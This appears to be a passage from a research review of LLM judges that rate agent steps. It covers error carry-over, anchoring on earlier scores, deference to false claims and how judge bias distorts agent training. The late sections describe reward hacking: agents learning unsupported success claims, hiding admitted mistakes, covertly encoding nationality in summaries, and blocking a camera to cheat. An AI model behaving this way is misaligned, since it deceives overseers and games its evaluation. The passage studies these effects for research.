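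The strongest proprietary judge and the strongest open one both gave too many +1 labels, including to steps the annotators had marked −1. Measured against this rule, they seem to penalize later steps too little for earlier errors. But a judge that missed the original error would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show how judges treat errors they have noticed.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the rule helps pick the best of eight runs for each question from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. A judge first kept the runs it rated successful, then used its step labels to choose among them. The table shows how often the chosen run was correct when the judge labelled steps with the rule and when it labelled each step independently.

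| Judge | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that carrying errors forward helps if the judge can reliably follow their consequences. The sample is small, though. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 53 questions. If that is the sample size, the rule gained seven questions for one judge, gained three for another and lost two for DeepSeek-V3.2. The task also favours carrying errors forward, because a run with an unrepaired error is likely to fail and the rule fills such a run with negative labels. The rule could therefore be good for picking runs even if it is a wrong measure of whether each step is correct on its own.

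### Rating a step against the input it received

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) keeps earlier errors out of the rating and deals with them afterwards. It represents a run as a graph that links each step to the steps whose outputs it used. The judge, GPT-4o, rates the agent's plan against the user's request. It rates each later step from 1 to 5 against the input that step received, not the original request. In the sales example, the judge should approve the addition if the agent added up the rows correctly.

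The judge sees the outputs of the earlier steps but not the scores it gave them. Guo and colleagues withhold the scores so that the judge won't simply agree with its own earlier verdicts. Once all the steps have ratings, a separate procedure classifies each step that scored below a threshold. If any steps that step depends on also scored below the threshold, the procedure marks the failure as propagated from the lowest-scoring of them. Otherwise, it marks the step as a root cause.

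The main test used 150 runs from agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. Human experts rated 987 steps and judged 195 to be failures. The comparison method used the same judge and scoring instructions but rated each step on its own, without the links.

| Measure | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Failing steps detected | 89% | 67% |
| False-positive rate | 7% | 15% |
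| Agreement with humans (kappa) | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Root causes correctly identified | 72% | 38% |

This is good evidence that a judge should see the outputs a step relied on. Detection also improved more for runs of six or more steps (28 percentage points) than for runs of three or fewer (15 points). However, both methods withheld the earlier scores, so the comparison can't show whether withholding them helped. Guo and colleagues also didn't test the same steps against the original request, so their results can't show whether rating a step against its own input is better.

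Across 450 test cases, 63% of failing steps reportedly inherited their failure from an earlier step. This figure presumably comes from the blame procedure, since the experts annotated only a third of the cases. The procedure counts any failing step with a failing predecessor as an inherited failure, even if the two mistakes were independent.

Another experiment came closer to testing carry-over. In 30 failing runs, Guo and colleagues replaced the output of the step suspected to be the root cause with a correct reference output, then rated the later steps again. The later ratings rose by an average of 2.3 points, and the result confirmed the suspected cause in 26 of the runs.

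A rise of 2.3 points on a five-point scale is large for a judge that is supposed to excuse steps for bad input. The later steps may have made the problem worse and deserved their low ratings, or the judge may have penalised them for an error from an earlier step. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it changed the input to the later steps, and Guo and colleagues say that it combines the effect of better input with the judge's sensitivity to that input.

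### Do correct earlier steps make a wrong step look right?

Process reward models often approve steps that are plausible but wrong. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call this over-crediting in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. On PRMBENCH, Song and colleagues' test of mathematical steps, the widely used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B approved 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones.

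In data that stop at the first error, every step labelled wrong has only correct steps before it. Those correct steps would be there whether or not they influenced the model, so their presence is not evidence of a halo effect, in which the model rates a step too highly because the steps before it were correct.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute over-crediting to the training labels instead. In PRM800K, a standard training set, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. Models usually learn to predict each of these labels separately, which could produce over-crediting without any halo. If a model starts with a 73.1% probability that a step is correct, the odds are 0.731/0.269, or about 2.7 to 1. Its score then falls below 0.5 only if the evidence is more than about 2.7 times as likely for a wrong step as for a correct one. This would apply whether the earlier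 steps were good or bad.

The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the model on pairs of candidate steps that follow the same earlier steps, and rewards it for scoring the correct candidate higher. To create more pairs, PRISM uses a later step from the same solution as the wrong candidate. That step may be true, but it doesn't yet follow from the earlier steps, so the model has to compare the candidate with the history.

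| Training | Wrong steps approved | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Separate labels, with the extra data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairs, without the extra data | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Training on pairs helped more than adding data, and the full method helped most. Part of the gain came from the model being stricter, which also made it reject three times as many correct steps. But when Agrawal and colleagues compared the two models over a range of cut-offs, PRISM had the better trade-off between the two kinds of error.

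The results show that training can reduce over-crediting, but not what causes over-crediting, because none of the main experiments changed the earlier steps while holding the rated step fixed. A direct test would place the same wrong step after a correct history and after the same history with an irrelevant mistake added. If the model approved the step equally often in both cases, a halo effect would be an unlikely explanation for the over-crediting.

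*LUCID* (2026), which presents a method for correcting judges of reasoning steps, found that GPT-5-mini rated later steps too low. The gap was largest for restatements in the last fifth of a solution, where the model's approval rate was 43.9 percentage points below the true rate. This fits poorly with a general halo effect, because if correct steps steadily built up trust, ratings should have drifted upwards in mostly correct solutions. However, the result can't isolate the effect of what the earlier steps contained, because it measures the effect of position and later steps also tended to be longer.

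### When is an error repaired?

A rule that stops the penalty after a correction must define what counts as a correction. In the sales example, the agent might explicitly correct the filter and reload the table but leave the old total in a draft email, so the error can still ruin the task.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests agents on 10,626 cases in which they take over a partly completed plan that contains errors. Each plan is a graph of subtasks, some of which can run in parallel. In Level 1, the error occurred in the latest round of work. Level 2 includes cases in which an error has affected several rounds or new errors have been added to an old one.

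The agent has to diagnose the errors and produce a new plan. A judge then scores the response on a detailed rubric, and several of its criteria would help to define a repair:

- whether the agent found the root cause or only described the symptom;
- whether it identified the later subtasks that the error had affected;
- whether it fixed those subtasks as well as the original failure;
- whether it left the sound parts of the plan alone.

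Scores were lower in Level 2 for all 17 models. The gap was 6.7 points for GPT-4o and 2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Rubric score, Level 1 | Rubric score, Level 2 | Tasks completed, Level 1 | Tasks completed, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 44.7 | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 94.8% | 94.1% |

Level 2 often has more errors as well as older ones, so the lower scores don't prove that an error becomes hard to repair because it spreads.

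The completion rates matter more for step ratings. All the models completed at least 88% of the tasks at both levels, even when their repairs scored badly. Because poor repairs rarely prevented completion, V(after) would barely differ between a precise repair and a clumsy one, and a judge asked about success would be right to rate them almost equally. A developer who cares about the quality of repairs would have to ask the judge about it directly.

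Guan and colleagues compared their judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, with human annotators on 400 cases for each of 13 criteria. The judge and the annotators gave the same score 80.7% of the time overall and 80.3% of the time on whether the agent had fixed the affected subtasks. These figures suggest that a judge can often tell whether a repair is complete when the prompt spells out what to check. Agreement could be lower on new cases, because the researchers refined the judge's prompt against human annotations. They were scoring agents and did not test whether an error in the history distorts a judge's ratings.

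### The repaired-error test

The cleanest test of carry-over would show a judge the same action in the same current state after two different histories, one with no earlier error and one with an error that the agent fully repaired. The bug-fix example from the start needs only small changes to serve as this test. The judge would rate the correct edit to `cart.py` at step 9, and the two versions would differ only at steps 3, 4 and 7.

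| Version | Steps 3, 4 and 7 | Files before step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Opens `discounts.py`, its tests and the change log | Original |
| Repaired error | Edits `discounts.py`, reruns the test, reverts the edit | Original |
| Unrepaired error | Edits `discounts.py`, reruns the test, opens the change log | Wrong edit still in place |

In all three versions, the agent has read the faulty function and the pricing rule before step 9 and has used the same number of steps. Its edit is equally well founded in each, so ratings of local correctness should be the same. If the repaired error lowers the rating by more than the rating varies between reruns of the judge, the difference is bias. The unrepaired error tests whether the judge takes earlier steps into account, because it should lower ratings of V(after).

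Success probability needs more care, since a repaired error may say something about the agent. Suppose that half of all agents are careful and succeed 90% of the time from this state, while the other half are careless and succeed 50% of the time. Suppose also that 10% of careful agents and 40% of careless ones would make the wrong edit at step 3. An agent that made it is careless with a probability of 80%, and its chance of success is

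$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.5=0.58.$$

For an agent that didn't make the edit, the same calculation gives 0.74. A judge would be right to rate V(after) 0.16 lower in the repaired version, even though the files are identical. An experimenter can remove this difference by telling the judge that another agent, the same one in every version, will take over after step 9, so that the history carries no information about who will finish the work. The experimenter can test improvement in the same way, because V(before) is also equal once the same agent takes over.

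A test for the opposite effect would replace the early error with an early success that has no bearing on step 9, such as a correct answer to a separate question from the user. It should include weak versions of the rated action as well as good ones, because a halo effect matters most when it leads the judge to overlook a mistake.

A brief search found no published experiment of this kind. In the closest one, Guo and colleagues replaced a faulty output with a correct one, but their experiment compares an error with no error, and the rated steps receive different input.

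*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) made controlled edits to the text around an error, but asked judges to locate the error rather than rate a later step. In the trajectories it used, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error, and a judge might have picked that step because of the gap. The experimenters filled in the missing reasoning with a neutral sentence, which moved the end of the reasoning to step 30. Only one of three judges' 536 correct answers moved to that step. When the experimenters used realistic reasoning about the task instead, none of the 361 correct answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved to step 30, although accuracy fell by 4.2 and 9.0 percentage points. These judges kept track of where an error was when the text after it changed, but the experiment didn't test whether they would lower a rating because of an error the agent had already repaired.

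## Do a judge's earlier scores and verdicts pull its next rating?

A judge that rates a trajectory step by step may see earlier ratings as well as earlier actions. In the bug-fix example, the prompt for step 9 could include a bare score from an earlier evaluation, such as "prior score: 2.1". The judge could also have rated steps 1 to 8 in the same conversation, so it would see its own eight verdicts before rating step 9. Or someone could have added a claim about the right verdict, such as a note that a reviewer has already judged the run a failure. Researchers have tested all three situations, but on single answers and whole runs rather than steps.

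### A low score from an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of a visible score. They used 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, with one fixed answer of moderate to good quality for each. Eight models scored the answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three prompts:

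- one with no information about earlier evaluations;
- one with a note that the answer was a revision;
- one with that note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the answer, but the prompt presented it as genuine. The team ran every combination of model, answer and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a valid rating. The table compares the third prompt with the first.

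| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though only just for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25, so the size of its shift depends a lot on which answers it scores.

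Gemma's average score moved much less than Llama 3.2 3B's, but its pass rate fell further, presumably because more of its scores were close to the pass mark.

The average shift was −0.05 for code review, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other three kinds of task. The code-review result varied between models and rests on five answers, so it is weak evidence that judges of coding agents are less affected.

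Among the 60 pairs of model and answer with a normal average between 3.0 and 4.5, the prior score still lowered ratings by 0.23 on average. This suggests that the drop doesn't occur only because scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise.

All the prior scores were below the pass mark because the experiment imitated a workflow in which only rejected answers come back for another evaluation. The experiment therefore can't show whether a high score would pull ratings up, or whether judges move towards the number or mark down anything that seems to have failed before. Showing judges a prior score of 4.8 for an answer they normally rate 4.0 would distinguish these two explanations, because the rating would rise only if judges move towards the number.

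### Does the size of the number matter?

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's ratings of one piece of creative writing. The average was 5.00 with no information about earlier evaluations, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with the full block. The team calls the response threshold-like because a low prior score in the full block reduced the rating by about the same amount whether it was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the ratings from the two larger Llama models hardly changed.

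When GPT-4.1 rated a summary, however, its rating rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. A straight line with that slope through the average gives a rating of 3.42 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.20 after 3.9, compared with 4.25 with no prior score. A score just below the pass mark had hardly any effect, which is closer to ordinary anchoring, so the threshold pattern doesn't hold even for all of GPT-4.1's ratings.

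Neither task isolates the effect of the score, because the full block also adds an attempt number. A clean test would need a matching block with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

Two instructions were also tested as remedies using the summary. One told the judge to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, and the other told it to ignore prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

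| Added instruction | No prior score | Low prior score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Reason through each criterion | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard earlier evaluations | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the total effect. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but showing any prior score still lowered ratings by nearly half a point. The warning raised ratings with a prior score from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised ratings without one by slightly more. A developer who looked only at the ratings with a prior score might wrongly conclude that the warning had removed half of the effect.

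### Wrong labels in real data

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. Humans had sorted the items into three classes, and an older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. When GPT-4.1 re-evaluated these 222 items, it chose the right class 21.6% of the time without the old, wrong label in the prompt and 11.3% of the time with it. Adding a revision note without the label had little effect (23.0%).

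For the other 219 items, the team supplied a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the supplied label on 17 of the 167 items it had classified correctly.

The warning was more useful here. With it, accuracy on the 219 items was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label, though the confidence interval allows a change of about five points either way. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy still fell by 5.5 points. On the 222 items the classifier had got wrong, the warning only halved the increase in answers that repeated the old label. Developers therefore can't assume that a warning that works on one task will work on another.

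### A run of verdicts in one conversation

Earlier verdicts on other items can also affect a judge. In a 2026 experiment, 12 models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. The models judged each of 63 test items in a fresh conversation and also after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The earlier verdicts were mostly positive, mostly negative or evenly mixed.

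The probability of an answer shifted by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the most common answer over ten repetitions changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Repeated answers in a fresh conversation agreed 96.9% of the time, so random variation probably explains only a small part of these changes. The average shift was 13.5 points on items where a model's fresh answers were most divided and 4.1 points where they were unanimous. Ignoring direction, mostly negative histories moved answers by 16.9 points on average and mostly positive ones by 11.1.

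The direction of these shifts is less certain. The researcher interprets them as a pull towards the majority verdict in the history. But in the worked examples, the score after a negative history is the change in the probability of "no", and it averaged −11.3 points, which would mean fewer "no" answers. In the five most extreme cases listed for GPT-4.1 Nano, the model rejected a comment in all ten fresh runs and accepted it in all ten after a mostly negative history. In a separate test of token probabilities on code review, both positive and negative histories also made "yes" more likely in both models.

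The histories may have shifted the ratings by teaching the models what standard to apply. All the earlier verdicts were accurate, and a judge that is too strict on its own could learn from examples of acceptable code. In that case, some of the shift would be justified, even though the items were unrelated.

The average shift was about the same after 50 turns of history as after 5. One exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose token probabilities moved further after 50 turns, by another 4 points with negative histories and 13 with positive ones.

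The researcher placed five negative verdicts at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout, and filled the other 45 turns with a balanced mixture. The shifts were similar, at 36, 39 and 38 points, but this is weak evidence that position doesn't matter, because the 45 balanced turns could have produced almost the whole effect. A fully balanced 50-turn history shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points on the same kind of items. Fifty factual questions and answers shifted them by only 5 and 18 points, which suggests that earlier verdicts mattered more than the mere presence of earlier conversation.

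Missing answers also make the size of the effect uncertain. About 7.1% of responses contained no clear yes or no, with higher rates for Qwen3 30B (28%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22%). The rate was 9.7% in fresh conversations and 6.3% to 7.4% after a history, which could distort the comparison. The standardised effect, which is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, was −0.17. Filling in all the missing answers in the way that most weakens the effect gives −0.025, and filling them in the way that most strengthens it gives −0.32, though neither extreme is likely.

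In another part of the experiment, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, so that their own answers formed the history. With the good items first, the ambiguous ones next and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. An unbiased judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse, though the researcher describes the rise as drift. The average shift from fresh judgments of the same items was only 1.5 points and was not statistically significant. When good and bad items alternated, the average shift was 11.6 points, but there was no significant trend with position.

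Code review was the most affected of the three domains here but the least affected in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why, and together they give little reason to think that judges of code are especially resistant to this effect.

### Does a model repeat what it did in the last turn?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied repetition in conversations directly, though not in judges. They looked at hallucinations (false answers), refusals, and sycophancy, which means going along with the user's stated view. If $+$ means that a behaviour occurs in a turn and $-$ that it doesn't, the carry-over from the previous turn is

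$$P(+\mid +)-P(+\mid -)=P(+\mid +)+P(-\mid -)-1.$$

It is zero if the previous turn makes no difference. Across three open models and six datasets, it averaged 31 percentage points.

Much of this could have come from the questions, because the team had placed similar ones one after another. A model that refuses one harmful request will probably refuse a similar one even with no memory of the first. To control for this, the team compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question after a turn that showed the behaviour and after a turn that didn't. The carry-over, calculated from the published probabilities, was about 3 points on both hallucination datasets, 5 and 17 points on the refusal datasets, and 13 and 20 points on the sycophancy datasets.

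These smaller figures are better evidence that a model's previous behaviour affects its next answer. In the uncontrolled conversations, the latest turn had the strongest influence, and the dependence mostly disappeared when consecutive questions were unrelated. Steps in one trajectory usually concern the same task, so a judge that rates them in one conversation might be more influenced by its earlier ratings than one that rates unrelated items. But Simhi and colleagues did not test verdicts, which are a different kind of behaviour from refusals.

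### Does gathering evidence remove the pull?

The judges discussed so far could read only the prompt. A judge with tools can check an earlier verdict by opening the agent's files, querying its database or running its tests. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether having tools protects a judge from the pull of earlier verdicts.

Four judges decided whether agents had completed tasks from five datasets, which covered databases, files, web research, terminal work and software repairs. Each judge evaluated each run three times, and the majority result was its verdict. The judges then repeated the process with an added claim that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The claimed expert verdict was therefore correct only when the judge's original verdict was wrong.

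| Judge | Accuracy without the claim | Correct verdicts overturned by a false claim | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% |

The last two columns pool the published counts over all five datasets. Access to the evidence did not remove the pull, and the most accurate judge was the easiest to mislead. However, all four judges accepted true claims more often than false ones. The evidence they gathered may have helped them distinguish true claims from false ones, or their wrong verdicts may have been less certain and easier to change.

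Changing a verdict isn't always a mistake from the judge's point of view. Suppose the evidence makes success 75% likely, but an independent expert who is right 90% of the time reports failure. The probability of success is then

$$\frac{0.75\times0.1}{0.75\times0.1+0.25\times0.9}=0.25,$$

so the judge should change its verdict. If the evidence makes success 99% likely, the same report lowers the probability only to about 92%, and the judge should keep its verdict.

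One case from Brown and colleagues is closer to the second situation. An agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the expert's claim that the run had failed, the judge checked the database and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.99. With the claim, it ran much the same checks and noted that all 200 records were there, but failed the run because the expert had said so.

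A panel of three models classified the reasons for such reversals. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's, the judge had reached the right conclusion before deferring to the claim. The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking too early or invented a reason for the new verdict.

The Claude judges were also more likely to give in on runs where they took more turns to investigate, while the open-weight judges were less likely to give in on such runs. The Claude judges may have taken more turns on the harder cases, so this doesn't show that investigating made them worse.

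The source and wording of the claim mattered too. In a related test, Sonnet read failed runs and marked which kinds of error they contained. It then read a claim that the remaining kinds were also present. It added 80% of them when the claim came from a domain expert and 38% when it came from an earlier language-model judge. Claims that used "definitely" had almost three times the effect of those that used "possibly". A step judge's own earlier verdict is most like a claim from another model, so the expert results probably overstate the risk.

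The claim's position may reduce that risk further, since a claim in the middle of the trajectory, written as one of the agent's messages, had about half the effect of one in the judge's main instructions. Brown and colleagues did not test earlier verdicts in the judge's own conversation, which are a different case.

False claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did on four of the five datasets. On the database tasks, for example, the figures were 61% and 34%. The exception was the software-repair dataset, at 21% and 36%.

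In a comparison of remedies, a one-line instruction not to defer to stated verdicts reduced Sonnet's harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. The instruction made the judge less responsive to all claims, including true ones.

### Unrelated items and steps of one trajectory

A verdict on one item is normally irrelevant to the rating of an unrelated item, except perhaps that it clarifies the standard. For example, rejecting one customer's meal gives a judge no reason to be harsher about another's. Steps in the same trajectory are different because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

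Suppose an agent builds a table at step 6 and uses it at step 20, but the judge's view of step 20 no longer includes step 6. Suppose also that 80% of such tables are correct, and that an earlier judge, which saw step 6 in full, flags 70% of wrong tables and 10% of correct ones. If it flagged this table, the probability that the table is correct falls to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.36.$$

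If the rating of step 20 depends on the table being correct, the earlier verdict should lower that rating considerably. Hiding all earlier verdicts would lose this information.

The earlier verdict is much less useful if the judge can still see the table and its source data, because it can check them itself. If it lowers the rating because of the table and again because an earlier judge marked the table down, it may count the same evidence twice. *AgentEval* avoids this by withholding earlier scores, but this works best when the outputs of the earlier steps contain everything the judge needs.

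Visible scores can also carry the judge's mistakes into later ratings. If JEV's mistakenly high prefix rating for putting the mug away cold had been visible when it rated the next step, taking the mug out again would have looked like undoing good work. The judge might then have marked down a necessary repair.

An experimenter could separate useful information from anchoring by showing a judge the same later step with a correct earlier verdict, a wrong one, or none. Each condition would need to be tested with and without the evidence behind the verdict. When the evidence is present and easy to check, a careful judge should give nearly the same rating in all three conditions. When it is missing, the judge should rely on the verdict only as much as the earlier judge's reliability warrants.

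## How do context effects reach an agent trained on step ratings?

Suppose a low earlier score in the prompt lowers a judge's next rating. If it would lower the ratings of all available actions equally, the same action still gets the highest rating, and the agent may learn much the same behavior. If it would lower some ratings more than others, the agent may learn to choose a different action.

To separate these cases, let $h$ now stand for the history before an action $a$, and let $r(h,a)$ be the rating that the action deserves. The judge's rating is then

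$$J(h,a)=r(h,a)+b(h)+d(h,a).$$

The offset $b(h)$ shifts the ratings of all actions at that history equally, and $d(h,a)$ is the part of the error that differs between actions. If two actions should be rated 0.8 and 0.6 but are rated 0.9 and 0.7, the whole error is an offset of 0.1. If they are rated 0.7 and 0.9, the average error is still 0.1, but the worse action now gets the higher rating.

### Why an offset cancels out on average

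A policy gradient method changes the agent's parameters $\theta$ so that actions with higher ratings become more likely. In the myopic version, each action gets credit only for its own rating, and the average update at history $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\big[J(h,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\big].$$

The expectation is on-policy, which means that the current agent chose the actions. The offset contributes

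$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,b(h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=b(h)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=b(h)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all the actions add up to one, so they can't all rise together, and the offset's effects on them cancel out. The offset is in effect an unintended baseline. A baseline is a number that developers subtract from the reward to reduce noise, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the same derivation for it. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) credits the result to Williams (1992) and Greensmith and colleagues (2004).

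The offset still affects the noise. Suppose the agent chooses A or B with equal probability, A is rated 0.8 and B is rated 0.6, and the only parameter is the log-odds of choosing A. Each sample then moves the parameter in proportion to its rating, up for A and down for B.

| Offset | Update if the agent chose A | Update if it chose B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.05 | 0.35 |
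| +0.2 | +0.50 | −0.40 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| −0.7 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |

The average is the same in every row, but the number of samples needed to bring its noise down to the size of the signal rises from 49 without an offset to 81 with an offset of +0.2. An offset of −0.7 removes the noise entirely because it happens to be the ideal baseline here. But Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the variance grows without bound as the offset moves away from its best value.

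### Where the cancellation weakens

The cancellation holds on average over many samples, but an agent on a long task may reach a particular history only once. Training then uses a single action from that history, and a lenient offset makes that action more likely whether it was good or bad. These effects average out only over many similar histories.

Clipping causes a bias that more samples don't remove. Developers often train on actions that a slightly older version of the agent chose. To correct for this, they weight each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they clip (cap) the ratio to keep the updates stable. An offset still cancels out with the exact ratio, but Han and Hu show that it generally doesn't when the ratio is clipped.

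Suppose the old agent chose A and B equally often and the new one chooses A 80% of the time. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. With a cap of 1.2, an offset $b$ contributes

$$b\,(0.5\times1.2\times0.2-0.5\times0.4\times0.8)=-0.04\,b.$$

With ratings of 0.8 and 0.6, the uncapped update is +0.032 and the capped one is zero. Adding an offset of +0.2 makes the capped update −0.008, so the agent becomes less likely to choose the better action.

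Before training on the ratings, developers usually subtract the average rating of a group of samples, which removes any shift that the whole group shares. But context effects tend to produce offsets that differ between the histories in the group, and subtracting the average doesn't remove those.

Many methods also divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two histories, each with one action rated 0.8 and one rated 0.6. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the better action leads by 2.0 after division. If the judge is 0.4 harsher at the second history, its ratings there fall to 0.4 and 0.2, and the group's standard deviation rises to 0.22. The lead then shrinks to 0.9 at both histories, which weakens the training signal even at the first, where the judge rated correctly.

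Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, trained agents with and without this division. Those trained without it succeeded more often on the harder tasks, such as WebShop, a simulated online shop, and there was no clear difference on the others. The rewards came from task outcomes, so the result doesn't show how much judge offsets matter.

### When later ratings count too

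When an action also gets credit for later ratings, an offset at a later history no longer cancels out, because the earlier action helped determine which history the agent reached.

Suppose an agent has changed a customer's address and has two steps left. In the first, it can either open the saved record to check the change or claim without looking that the change is confirmed. In the second, it writes either a full report or a vague one. The full report deserves a rating of 0.6 and the vague one 0.4, whichever first step the agent took, but the judge rates either report 0.3 too high if the history contains a confident claim of success.

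| First action | Its rating | Full report | Vague report | Total with the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the record | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Claims confirmation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Under myopic training, the agent learns to open the record, because that action is rated 0.7 and the unsupported claim 0.5. It also learns to write the full report, which is rated 0.2 higher than the alternative whichever action came first. If training adds up the ratings, the agent learns to make the unsupported claim, because that path totals 1.4 and opening the record totals 1.3. Without the judge's leniency, the unsupported path would total only 1.1. Discounting the second rating corrects this only if the discount factor is below two-thirds. Feng and colleagues, for example, used 0.95.

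Longer tasks make this distortion worse. If a judge rates each of the ten steps after an action 0.05 too leniently, the action's total rises by 0.5. Harshness can also distort behaviour. If a judge marks down every step after an admitted mistake, including good repairs, summed ratings reward the agent for not admitting mistakes.

Even a constant offset in the ratings can change the agent's behavior if the agent controls when the task ends. If every rating is 0.3 too high, each additional step earns the agent an extra 0.3, so it has a reason to take more steps.

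A judge that sees what happened after an action can let those later events affect its rating, even when training is myopic. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 to every rating in a trajectory that succeeds. If action A leads to success 60% of the time and action B 40%, A gains 0.12 on average and B gains 0.08. The bonus favors A by 0.04, so it acts as a small outcome reward rather than a constant offset that would cancel out.

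Reward hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a frozen model's results, because the approval then carried information back from the outcome even though the update was myopic. The agent summarised loan applications for that model and was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

### When a view reverses the order of two actions

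Myopic training does not protect against errors in the difference between two actions' ratings. In the invoice example, the user told the agent at step 1 not to email any customers. Suppose the agent can retry the import at step 38 with the email option on or off. With the full prefix, a judge might rate the retry 0.2 with email on and 0.8 with it off. If truncation has removed the instruction, notifying customers may look helpful, and the ratings might become 0.7 with email on and 0.6 with it off.

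If the agent initially chooses each action half the time, the average change in the log-odds of sending the emails is a quarter of the difference between the ratings. This change is −0.15 with the full prefix and +0.025 with the shortened one. With the shortened prefix, the agent therefore learns to send the emails, even if the instruction is still in its own prompt. A baseline can't fix this because it subtracts the same number from both ratings. More data makes the agent more likely to learn the wrong action.

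In the mug trajectory, JEV rated the premature placement above opening the microwave when given the prefix, but below it when given the whole trajectory. These two steps had different histories, so part of the change could be an offset. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues compared actions at the same history, though it used the models to choose actions rather than rate them. In 116 ALFWorld states where the agent could put an object down too early, JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to doing so and 14.6% to the steps that had to come first. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, these figures changed to 2.5% and 77.6%.

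JEV could evidently identify the required step, but it ranked the easier one higher. It had the complete prefix, so full context doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. If a judge's ratings put the two steps in the same order, myopic training on them would teach an agent to put the mug away without heating it.

Counting later rewards could correct such mistakes, but it could also encourage cheating. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where an agent had to push one box into a hole and could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. They calculated ideal approval from the intended behaviour and then added noise to it. The noisier the approval, the further ahead training had to count rewards for the agent to complete the task. Counting rewards further ahead also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

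### Filtering data and comparing trajectories

Some developers use ratings to select training examples instead of computing a policy gradient. They might keep every step rated above a cut-off and train the agent to imitate those steps. The cancellation doesn't apply here because the filter compares each rating with a fixed number, not with the ratings of other actions after the same history.

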